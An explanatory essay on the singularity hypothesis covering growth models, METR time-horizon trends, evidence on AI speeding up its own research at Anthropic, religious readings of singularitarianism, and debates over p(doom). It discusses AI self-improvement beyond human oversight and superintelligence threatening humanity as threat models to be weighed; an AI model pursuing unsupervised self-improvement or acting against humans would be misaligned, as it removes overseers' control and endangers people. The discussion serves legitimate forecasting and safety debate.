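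Chalmers gave a simple example that he called a speed explosion. Suppose designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on, so speed would become infinite after four years. Physical limits would stop the growth well before that point, as Chalmers said, but perhaps not before the machines had far surpassed people.

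If intelligence grew exponentially, doubling every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad cites, it doubles in seven and a half months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

### A singularity due in November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois applied an equation of this kind to the human population. In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. The researchers suggested that people are different because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate more effectively against nature and grow faster.

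They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best. The feedback k came out at almost exactly 1, and the curve was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where τ is the number of years left until the singularity. It typically missed the estimates by about 7%, which is remarkable for two thousand years of history. The date of the singularity was 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The decimal falls on 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday, and the precision was a joke. (So was their remark that our descendants would be squeezed to death before they could starve.)

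For the middle of 2023, τ is 3.37 years. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 3.33, and dividing 179 billion by 3.33 gives about 54 billion people.

| Middle of year | Population from the equation | Actual population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.06 billion |

For decades after 1960, the world's population was larger than the equation predicted. In 1987, the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The predicted population overtook the actual one in the 1990s and then rose far above it.

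The equation stopped fitting because birth rates fell. Von Foerster's feedback depended on people turning extra resources into extra children, as they had for most of history. In the twentieth century, couples in one country after another chose to have fewer children than they could feed. The equation would have failed soon anyway, because by the middle of 2023 it required the population to grow by 29% a year, which would mean more than one baby a year for every woman of childbearing age.

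Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO₂ Emissions*, fitted the curve again with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found hyperbolic growth only between about 1700 and 2000, with a singularity in 2030, and slower growth before that. He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. To follow the slowdown since 2000, he replaced the infinite point with a rounded peak:

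N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Here C is 263 billion, and population peaks at about 8.2 billion in 2030. But this formula always peaks in the year of the singularity it replaces, whatever the data, so the formula itself partly determines that date. In the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Von Foerster's failure is a good reason to distrust anyone who predicts a singularity by extending a curve. The curve had closely matched two millennia of data with no sign of the coming break, and the three researchers were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last data point. They also had a plausible mechanism, so having a mechanism isn't enough. Each link in the loop has to keep holding, and their weak link was the one between wealth and children.

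### Turning money into researchers

People who expect a singularity can accept all of this and argue that AI repairs the broken link. Through most of history, more people meant more ideas, more ideas meant more food, and more food meant more people. When families stopped growing with their income, a richer society could still build more tractors, but tractors don't produce new ideas. An AI that can do research would change this, because a company could spend its profits on chips and run more AI researchers on them. Their discoveries would bring in more money to buy more chips. The number of researchers could then grow without people having more children or spending twenty years raising them.

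This is a good argument that the loop could close again. Whether it would then run away depends on k. Suppose better software lets the same computers run proportionately more AI researchers. In the usual economic model of research, k is then λ − β, where λ measures how much the pace of research rises with the number of researchers, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If λ is larger, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, but if β is larger, progress slows down even though every researcher is a machine.

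Thorstad mainly argues that β will dominate, at least over the long run that a singularity requires. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the first fish are easy to catch and the rest live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Keeping Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever works on it.

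Thorstad is right about that, but his chip example supports him less than it seems to. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, while research effort rose only eighteenfold. If the researchers had run on chips, their number might have grown in proportion to the transistors, and effort would then have grown far faster than the difficulty did. Drug research appears to have gained much less from added effort. Nobody knows whether AI research will resemble chip research or drug research once machines do most of it. Thorstad himself notes that some models of an intelligence explosion include diminishing returns and still produce an explosion.

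Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the argument. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part may be experiments, which need large amounts of computing power however clever the person or program that designs them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, ten times as many researchers with the same computers make progress only about three and a half times faster. That lowers λ to 0.55, which may no longer be larger than β.

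A related worry is that many improvements in AI methods work well only in very large training runs. If so, some past progress in software came from bigger computers, and software progress would slow if computers stopped getting bigger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but thinks the effect is small. The size of the effect depends on how companies measure their progress, and he guesses that they measure it every few months, too short a time for the size of training runs to change much.

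Computing also faces physical limits. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers argues that limits matter only if they are close, and that it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently stopped near the highest intelligence that physics allows. This is a good answer to the claim that machines can't greatly surpass people, but it does less to show that they will do so quickly, since mines, power stations and factories take years to build.

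Thorstad also argues that enormous increases in computing power have led to modest gains in ability. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computation has produced roughly linear improvement. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. One answer is that an explosion doesn't need each AI to be vastly more intelligent if there can be vastly more of them. This answer is only partial, because a million mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would.

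All these objections rest on a point about the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks that extremely fast growth over many orders of magnitude is so unusual that it needs extraordinary evidence, and he finds the existing arguments too thin. Chalmers's argument requires only a hundredfold increase, not an infinite one, but even that needs strong feedback to last through dozens of generations of machines that nobody has built. On present evidence, Thorstad seems right that this is unproven, but his arguments don't show that it is improbable.

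### The pace of progress in 2026

Thorstad wrote in a 2024 paper that nobody had yet offered a plausible measure of ability that grew exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a well-known candidate. METR gives AI models tasks that skilled people have also attempted, and a model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

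The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, the doubling time could change as well, and the available data don't settle that.

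Forecasters have struggled to keep up. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original guess, though it comes from different tasks.

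Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days. Hyperbolic growth would make doubling times shrink, but these have shrunk slowly. With von Foerster's k of 1, growth that took 210 days to double the first time would have become infinite after 420 days. A single increase in speed, followed by ordinary exponential growth, could produce much the same figures.

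Time horizons also leave a lot out. METR tested models on some tasks that call for judgement, and they did less well on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds a similar pattern in other data. The acceleration it measures is mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, which makes it easier to train models by trial and error. This matters for Chalmers's argument because research needs judgement about what to try next as well as skill at carrying it out.

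Any claim that AI is improving exponentially faces a deeper difficulty. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, the same progress can be exponential on one measure and a straight line on another, such as its logarithm. Chalmers noticed this about intelligence in 2010 and asked only for a measure that fits people's intuitive idea of it. The speed of research is easier to interpret. If a laboratory now does in six months what used to take it a year, its research speed has doubled, whatever scale is used for ability.

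### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Fast progress alone doesn't show that a runaway has started. People could be producing all of it, with more money and better ideas. In a runaway, AI's own contribution speeds up progress, and the faster progress increases that contribution enough to keep the process accelerating.

Some of the conditions for a singularity are in place. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in model ability. He disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had supposed. This weakens the objection from physical limits, because software can improve much faster than anyone can build a chip factory. But he also called computing power perhaps the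 most important resource for AI research, as people who worry about bottlenecks would expect. He was concerned enough about self-improvement to write that developers must avoid it "without human oversight".

The most direct evidence comes from inside his company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research there, and Newsroom America reports its finding that the pace may have doubled. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

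Tadepalli questions METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computers for their experiments, and the extra computers speed up research too. Once he counted those computers, AI's share fell below half.

A new training method could also explain the acceleration. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, the pseudonymous author compared the records of OpenAI and Anthropic on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Nobody credited that to AI doing research, because AI agents weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit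 from the same method a year later. In the growth equation, *a* would then have risen once at each company, and *k* could still be zero.

The industry-wide data fit that reading, though they don't prove it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. To tell a single step from a feedback loop, researchers would need to know whether the pace keeps rising and how much of the rise remains after accounting for extra computing power. AI companies have much of the relevant data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing power, and it includes some of Anthropic's own figures.

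### When researchers expect human-level AI

Thorstad cites two 2016 surveys of AI researchers. In one, by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100, though the question's wording affected the answers somewhat. In the other, Müller and Bostrom asked the most-cited researchers, whose median answers were a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. Both surveys are ten years old and predate METR's trend, which begins in 2019, so many of the respondents may have changed their estimates since.

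These forecasts cover when machines will match people, but not how fast the machines would improve after that. A person can expect human-level AI within a few decades and still doubt that runaway improvement will follow. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false.

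## The view that the singularity is a secular faith

Thorstad thinks the arguments for a singularity are weak, yet many intelligent people find the idea compelling. Some scholars of religion explain its appeal by saying that it serves the same function as a religious faith. They compare it with the belief that the world will soon end and that God will overthrow the present order and save the righteous.

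The novelist Ken MacLeod made a cruder version of this claim when he called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", after the moment when some Christians expect Jesus to lift the faithful into heaven. The science journalist John Horgan borrowed the phrase in 2008. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he cited Yudkowsky's beliefs and the geneticist Francis Collins's belief in the resurrection of Jesus as examples of smart people believing things he finds preposterous. Horgan's astonishment isn't an argument, but the scholars have made a more careful comparison.

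### An apocalypse without God

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, has developed the comparison furthest. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books about robots and AI.

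Geraci's ancient sources include the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul and Jewish texts such as 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. His main modern sources are the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* and *Robot*, and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*. His book *Apocalyptic AI* also draws on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life.

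Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, described the parallels in the first four rows below.

| | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is wrong now | Evil powers make good people suffer | Minds learn slowly, forget quickly and die with their bodies |
| The coming break | God will soon defeat evil, as he has planned | Machines will soon overtake people, as the evolution of technology requires |
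| The world afterwards | An eternal kingdom free of evil | Intelligence spreads through the universe, and minds live in virtual worlds |
| Escape from death | The saved receive glorified bodies, and the dead rise | People copy their minds into machines, and simulations bring back the dead |
| How anyone knows | God reveals it to a prophet | Trends in technology reveal it to people who can read them |

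The last row uses the original meaning of "apocalypse". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, note that the word properly refers to a text recording a divine revelation. Kurzweil's equivalent is the exponential curve, which he thinks most people misread. Geraci and Robinson also see a similar order of events in Revelation, where Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before its final destruction, and in the robotics books, where technology produces an earthly paradise before machines replace biological life.

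The parallel is closest on death and weakest on judgement. Revelation separates the righteous from the wicked, but in Moravec and Kurzweil the enemy is the human body, which everyone has. The nearest thing to a last judgement is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong member posted in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes anyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion at the University of Zurich, examines its debt to older religious arguments in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017). The title refers to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. But the basilisk was one member's speculation, and Yudkowsky banned discussion of it, so it's poor evidence of what most people on the forum believed.

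Geraci also tried to find out how far these ideas had spread. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one of the books, though he recruited respondents through hobby websites. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. When the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity in 2008, most contributors thought it was far off or impossible. The evidence suggests that many people in the field knew of these ideas, but it doesn't show that many believed them.

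The comparison also covers only part of the idea of a singularity. Geraci chose authors who promise immortality, but Good's argument for an intelligence explosion contains no such promise.

### Where the resemblance comes from

Geraci also writes that the belief in copying minds into machines comes from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture, even though most of the authors reject God. He supports this with the example of Japan, where he thinks Buddhism and Shinto have given people other ways of thinking about robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, and when Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them.

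The example is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and Geraci himself says the subject needs considerably more data. Religious hopes and hopes for the singularity may also share a cause. Hughes (2012), who ran an institute sympathetic to transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing), observes that humans have imagined radically better lives for as long as they have been capable of abstract thought. If so, Revelation and *The Singularity Is Near* might resemble each other because both respond to the fear of death, even if the first did not influence the second.

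Singler proposes a looser kind of influence, which she calls "epistemic osmosis" in Farsight's *Deus in Machina*. She thinks people who speculate about personhood and the purpose of life pick up centuries-old ideas, which in Western futurism are mostly Protestant. Besides reading books, she followed discussions on LessWrong and attended a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain with about sixty participants, mostly young men at university. At the conference she suggested that the organisers' search for an ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like theology, and they strongly denied it.

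Their denial doesn't refute her, since people can absorb an idea without knowing where it came from. But this also makes osmosis hard to test, because the theory fits believers whether they notice the religious pattern or sincerely reject it. Singler doesn't try to settle whether any of these beliefs are true, a position she calls "methodologically agnostic".

Some believers in the singularity embrace its connection to religion. Horváth (2026) draws on research among Mormon transhumanists to describe a "technognostic" religiosity that combines confidence in technology with a religious hope for transcendence. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church, Way of the Future, reasoning that an AI able to do everything a god can do is effectively a god. But such people are unusual. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 84% of those who answered the question on religion said they held no religious views.

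### The TESCREAL critique

A more political criticism is about what the faith leads its followers to do. At the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced, the scholar Syed Mustafa Ali criticised Geraci for leaving out the history of race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson called this a "powerful remonstrance". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the best-known argument of this kind.

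Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies and explained it in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The first four are transhumanism, Extropianism (transhumanism's organised form around 1990), singularitarianism and cosmism, the hope that humans will merge with technology and spread through space. The others are Rationalism, effective altruism, which uses calculation to decide how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives priority to the far future. Torres draws on the published writings and public statements of prominent people in these movements, and on records of who founded and funded their organisations.

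According to Torres, some twentieth-century atheists felt that their lives lacked the meaning and hope that religion gives, so they invented a religion in which people build heaven themselves. It offers eternal life, and those who die too early can have their bodies frozen in the hope of revival. AGI takes the place of God, or of a demon if it turns on its makers. On this account, doomers and accelerationists share a faith but disagree about whether AGI will be kind. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but argues that profit alone can't explain why companies are trying to build AGI.

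Gebru and Torres published the full paper in 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, an introduction to the paper from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, traces much of the motivation for AGI to Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), the paper also argues that nobody can safely build a system whose uses are undefined. This engineering objection is equally strong whether or not people at AI companies treat the singularity as a faith.

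Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. It describes the seven beliefs as loosely connected and treats cosmism as a near-synonym for Extropianism. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven as a TESCREAList. This very broad definition includes both Yudkowsky, who wants work towards superintelligence stopped, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls developing AI a moral obligation and has used the label for himself. They may well hope for a similar distant future, but the label doesn't distinguish people who would support a ban on superintelligence work from people who would oppose one.

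The claim about motives needs more support. Letters, memoirs or interviews could show that particular people took up transhumanism because they missed religion. Torres mentions that Sam Altman signed up with a company that preserves brains for later uploading, which is good evidence that he was interested in living longer, but not that he was looking for a substitute for God.

### What singularitarians asked of one another

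Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. According to a short history on the Alignment Forum, he didn't do much with the word. When Yudkowsky decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the term, and Plus agreed.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, changed the meaning from a believer to an activist, "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". He gave four principles that define a singularitarian:

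- **Singularity.** The event is at the centre of a member's ideals. Members could disagree about what it would be like, from very fast economic growth to godlike minds.
- **Activism.** A member works to bring it about. Yudkowsky scored people who help when a chance comes up at 25%, people who look for chances at 50%, and people who plan and create them at 80%.
- **Ultratechnology.** The event is natural and comes from technology, which works by pressing a button, unlike magic, which works by chanting a spell.
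- **Globalism.** A member doesn't seek a private singularity and must be willing to share the fate of everyone else, even if that fate is extinction.

Yudkowsky clearly expected people to call this a religion, and wanted to keep mystics from taking over the word. He accepted that someone who believed the singularity would set off the biblical Armageddon could join, as long as they kept that belief out of the engineering, but he thought anyone who wanted Armageddon should use another name, such as "Armageddonist".

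He added five principles that describe members without defining them. Under "Apotheosis" he hoped that every human being would keep growing forever. He wrote that about 150,000 people die every day and that he could face this because he was working to stop it. He also thought that anyone who imagines a far more intelligent mind starts to reshape themselves in its image, much as Christians have tried to imitate Christ.

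Other principles are much less church-like. "Independence" gives nobody, including Yudkowsky, authority over other members, and he wrote that the principles were not articles of faith. He also hedged in a way that the prophets Geraci studied did not. He wrote that the hope for an end to suffering was "not a promise" and could "never be a promise", and he allowed that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of humans and might break them up for atoms.

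Yudkowsky once thought the best chance of survival was to create the singularity as fast as possible. He argued that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He opposed banning dangerous technologies, partly because he expected rogue states and terrorists to develop them anyway. He later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and the institute he co-founded now wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development that leads towards superintelligence. This is a large change on a central point of doctrine, though religious people also change their minds.

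Kurzweil gave the word a third meaning in *The Singularity Is Near*, where a singularitarian is someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, a writer who has the word on his business card uses it for a set of views about AGI. The word has thus largely returned to Plus's original sense, and a person can be a singularitarian without acting on those views.

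### Kurzweil's hopes about death

Geraci notes that Kurzweil has called his work on the singularity a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. Kurzweil thinks the singularity will transform the ideas that give meaning to people's lives, including the idea of death, and that understanding the singularity changes how a person sees their own life. CTNS, a centre for theology and the natural sciences, quotes his description of minds "freed from the enclosure of our skulls" and growing millions of times more intelligent.

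He hopes to live to see it. In 2004 he and a doctor, Terry Grossman, published *Fantastic Voyage*, subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. The plan was to use existing medicine to stay healthy until better medicine arrived, and to repeat this until death from ageing became avoidable. He has also kept his dead father's papers and belongings so that an AI might one day use them to recreate him.

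These hopes rest on Kurzweil and Moravec's view that a person's identity lies in the pattern of their brain and not in their particular body, so that an accurate copy is as good as the original. A common objection is that if a machine copied a brain without destroying it, the original person would exist alongside the copy and would probably not agree to die just because the copy would live on. Recreating Kurzweil's father is harder still, because the pattern of his brain no longer exists and a few boxes of papers record very little of it.

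None of this follows from an intelligence explosion, because machines could surpass people without anyone learning to copy a brain. People might also learn to copy brains without an explosion. Kurzweil's forecast combines the two, so a reader who wants to live forever has a reason to hope that both are true.

The same hope shaped Yudkowsky's early view of how fast to pursue the singularity. He argued against delay partly because it would condemn people then alive to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were living, and he wanted them to survive until the Apotheosis.

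### Whether the resemblance counts against the forecast

Geraci has sometimes used his comparison to judge whether the predictions are likely to come true. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he suggests that it casts doubt on transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But he concedes that Kurzweil and Moravec can point to real technological achievements, which is at least more promising than a vision in the night.

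The argument from past failures depends on how one classifies the forecast. No predicted apocalypse has come true, but forecasts of powerful new technology have a much higher success rate. In 1939, a small group of physicists with specialist knowledge warned governments that a new kind of bomb could destroy a large part of a port city. They were predicting a break in history, they wanted urgent action, and they were right. Public health officials who promised to rid the world of smallpox, which had killed people for thousands of years, were right too. To judge whether the singularity belongs with these cases or with the failed apocalypses, one has to look at the evidence about machines rather than the resemblance to religion.

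Kurzweil makes a similar reply. He says his predictions come from data on the exponential growth of computing, which anyone can check. His hopes about his father don't affect how fast a chip runs, but they may affect the steps that call for judgement, such as estimating how much computing power a human mind needs. Readers have good reason to trust him less on those steps.

Comparing forecasters' dates with their ages is a weak test for wishful thinking, because a forecast of a few decades made in middle age will fall within a long life whatever the forecaster hopes. Good and Vinge were both 48 when they made their forecasts, and Kurzweil was about 57. Good was 84 at the end of the century in which he expected an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge would have been 86 at the end of 2030, the last year in his range, and Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, the year he predicted. Chalmers looked further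 ahead and thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, when he would be 134.

Vague dates are a better reason for distrust. In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Singler and Watts (2024) observe that AGI "always seems to be in the future" and suggest viewing AI as a millenarian project, one that expects an imminent transformation of the world. Good's date did pass, and the idea survived. But people waiting for the second coming have no partial results to examine, whereas METR can measure the length of the tasks an AI completes. Those measurements show a great deal of progress, though they could have shown none.

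The comparison with religion is more damaging on the question of how anyone would know that a singularity has happened. The American preacher William Miller predicted that Jesus would return in 1844. When that didn't happen, some of his followers decided that the date was right but that the event had taken place in heaven. People can defend a prediction of a singularity in the same way if they define it loosely enough, and Sam Altman's definition includes no single event that could fail to happen.

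Even if every forecaster had a religious motive, Good's argument would still need an answer, because readers can check its steps for themselves. A motive is a reason to discount testimony, which people accept because they trust the speaker. Some critics may reject the singularity because it sounds embarrassing, but that is no reason to discount their arguments either.

The comparison is more useful for understanding what the belief does for people and institutions. Geraci argued in 2010 that these ideas influence public decisions whether or not they are plausible. His examples include a 2007 US congressional committee report on nanotechnology that cited Kurzweil and discussed the singularity. He borrows the historian David Chidester's term "authentic fake" for something that isn't really a religion but does some of what a religion does, such as giving people a community and a sense of purpose.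 Chidester has found the same thing in baseball and Coca-Cola, so something can play this role and still be real.

A longing for heaven also explains optimists better than pessimists. It might explain why Kurzweil expects to be able to escape death. It does much less to explain the views of Yudkowsky, who once hoped to keep his grandparents alive until the singularity and now thinks superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods.

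## The view that stating a p(doom) is useful

Comparing a forecast to a religion can't show how likely the forecast is to come true. Defenders of p(doom) think that most people who argue about AI already have a view on that likelihood, and that a percentage is the clearest way to state it.

### Numbers for events that can happen only once

A common objection to p(doom) is that probabilities apply only to events people can repeat and count, such as drawing balls from an urn. Scott Alexander answered it in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagined experts studying whether people can land on Mars by 2050 and reporting that it is very unlikely. Nobody would object to the report, although the experts haven't counted anything. But "very unlikely" also describes a landing on Pluto by 2050 and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, which would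 mean overturning known physics. A space agency would plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, and "unlikely" could mean either.

In January 2026, Yoshua Bengio told *Fortune* that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks. His estimate of p(doom) in 2023 was about 20%, and that description fits a fall to either 15% or 2%.

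Some people worry that a percentage claims more knowledge than the speaker has. Alexander replied with an example of three coins. The first is fair, the second is biased in an unknown direction, and the third may be some unknown process whose two outcomes someone has labelled heads and tails at random. The chance of heads is 50% in every case, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of evidence behind it. Anyone who wants to know about the evidence can ask. This seems right, but it means that a p(doom) leaves out how much evidence the speaker has, which is important. If two people both say 20% and one of them has studied the question for ten years, a single new argument should probably change the other person's estimate more.

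People also have to act on one-off events whether or not they name a number. In Alexander's example, an oil trader who thinks the price of oil would change if Congress impeached the president has to take some position. Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, might put the chance of impeachment at 17%, and over many such decisions a trader who used its figures would do better than one who guessed. Alexander joked that anyone with a metaphysical objection to calling the figure a probability could call it a "shmrobability", as long as they treated it exactly like a probability. By the same reasoning, a government that lets companies build superintelligence is treating the risk as acceptable even if no official states a figure.

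This is a strong argument that one-off probabilities make sense. It doesn't show that anyone's probability of an AI catastrophe is accurate, since forecasters can check their record on impeachments but not on extinctions. Alexander accepts that people should hold estimates about AI more lightly than estimates about Mars or impeachment. He also says that someone who knew nothing about the question should answer 50%, which the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* attacks. The podcasters have a point, because total ignorance gives 50% only if you count two outcomes. If you count three (extinction, a permanent loss of control and neither of these), each gets a third. But Alexander's defence doesn't need the 50%, because everyone knows something relevant, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

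Another complaint is that people quote probabilities instead of giving arguments. Alexander thinks "Bengio's p(doom) is 20%" is the same kind of statement as "climatologists believe global warming is real". Neither is an argument, but from either you can learn that an expert has found some arguments convincing and that you might want to read them. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to p(doom), because climatologists largely agree, whereas prominent AI researchers have given figures from below 0.01% to above 99%. One researcher's number is therefore a much weaker reason to change your mind.

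### Finding out where people disagree

Liron Shapira, host of the online show Doom Debates, regularly asks his guests for their p(doom). He grants that if everyone's answer fell between 10% and 90%, debating whether 30% or 70% was better would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. He thinks the answer may give only about one bit of useful information, as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question, but that this bit matters more than most of what follows.

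Shapira's best example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, whose p(doom) is above 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, whose p(doom) is below 0.1%. Tegmark's odds of doom are at least 9 to 1 and Ball's are at most 1 to 999, so they differ by a factor of about 9,000 or more. Shapira found the debate much clearer once they had given these numbers, and he thinks the numbers explain most of their disagreement about policy. He may well be right, but their views on policy could also have influenced their numbers, since people who already dislike regulation, or campaign for it, have a motive to arrive at an estimate that supports their position.

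It can also be hard to tell from an expert's words how worried they are. A climate scientist and an AI researcher may both call the risk in their field "high" and seem cheerful at work, even if the AI researcher thinks everyone will probably die. Asking each of them for a probability makes the difference clear.

*In partial defence of p(doom)*, a post from the rationalist community, describes how its writer uses a person's p(doom) to choose what to discuss with them. If someone at a leading AI company says less than 1%, the writer assumes that they probably don't know the arguments and may explain them. If they say 80%, the two already agree on the main point and can discuss what a person in that job should do. But someone who gives a low figure may know the arguments well. Yann LeCun has heard them for years and still gives a figure below 0.01%. It is safer to ask "why?", as the post also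 suggests.

The writer's own p(doom) is about 80%. Most of the remaining 20% is for the possibility that the US government stops everyone from creating superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, and a little is for being completely wrong. The 80% is therefore largely a forecast about politics, since the writer thinks doom is close to certain without government action. A commenter noticed that this left almost no room for AI research to run into a serious obstacle, which the commenter considered at least 10–20% likely. Stating the number had exposed an assumption and moved the discussion on to it, as defenders of the practice hope it will.

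A participant in a forecasting tournament on existential risks found it frustrating to argue about a precisely defined p(doom), but learned from the arguments that people mainly disagreed about whether AI would transform the world this century.

Shapira's tool for this next stage is the Doom Train, a list of eleven claims such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "AI won't be a physical threat". He thinks that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* uses these claims for both the estimate in its title and an earlier, lower one. The estimate rose partly because some of the claims were given different probabilities, so readers can find out which ones and argue about them.

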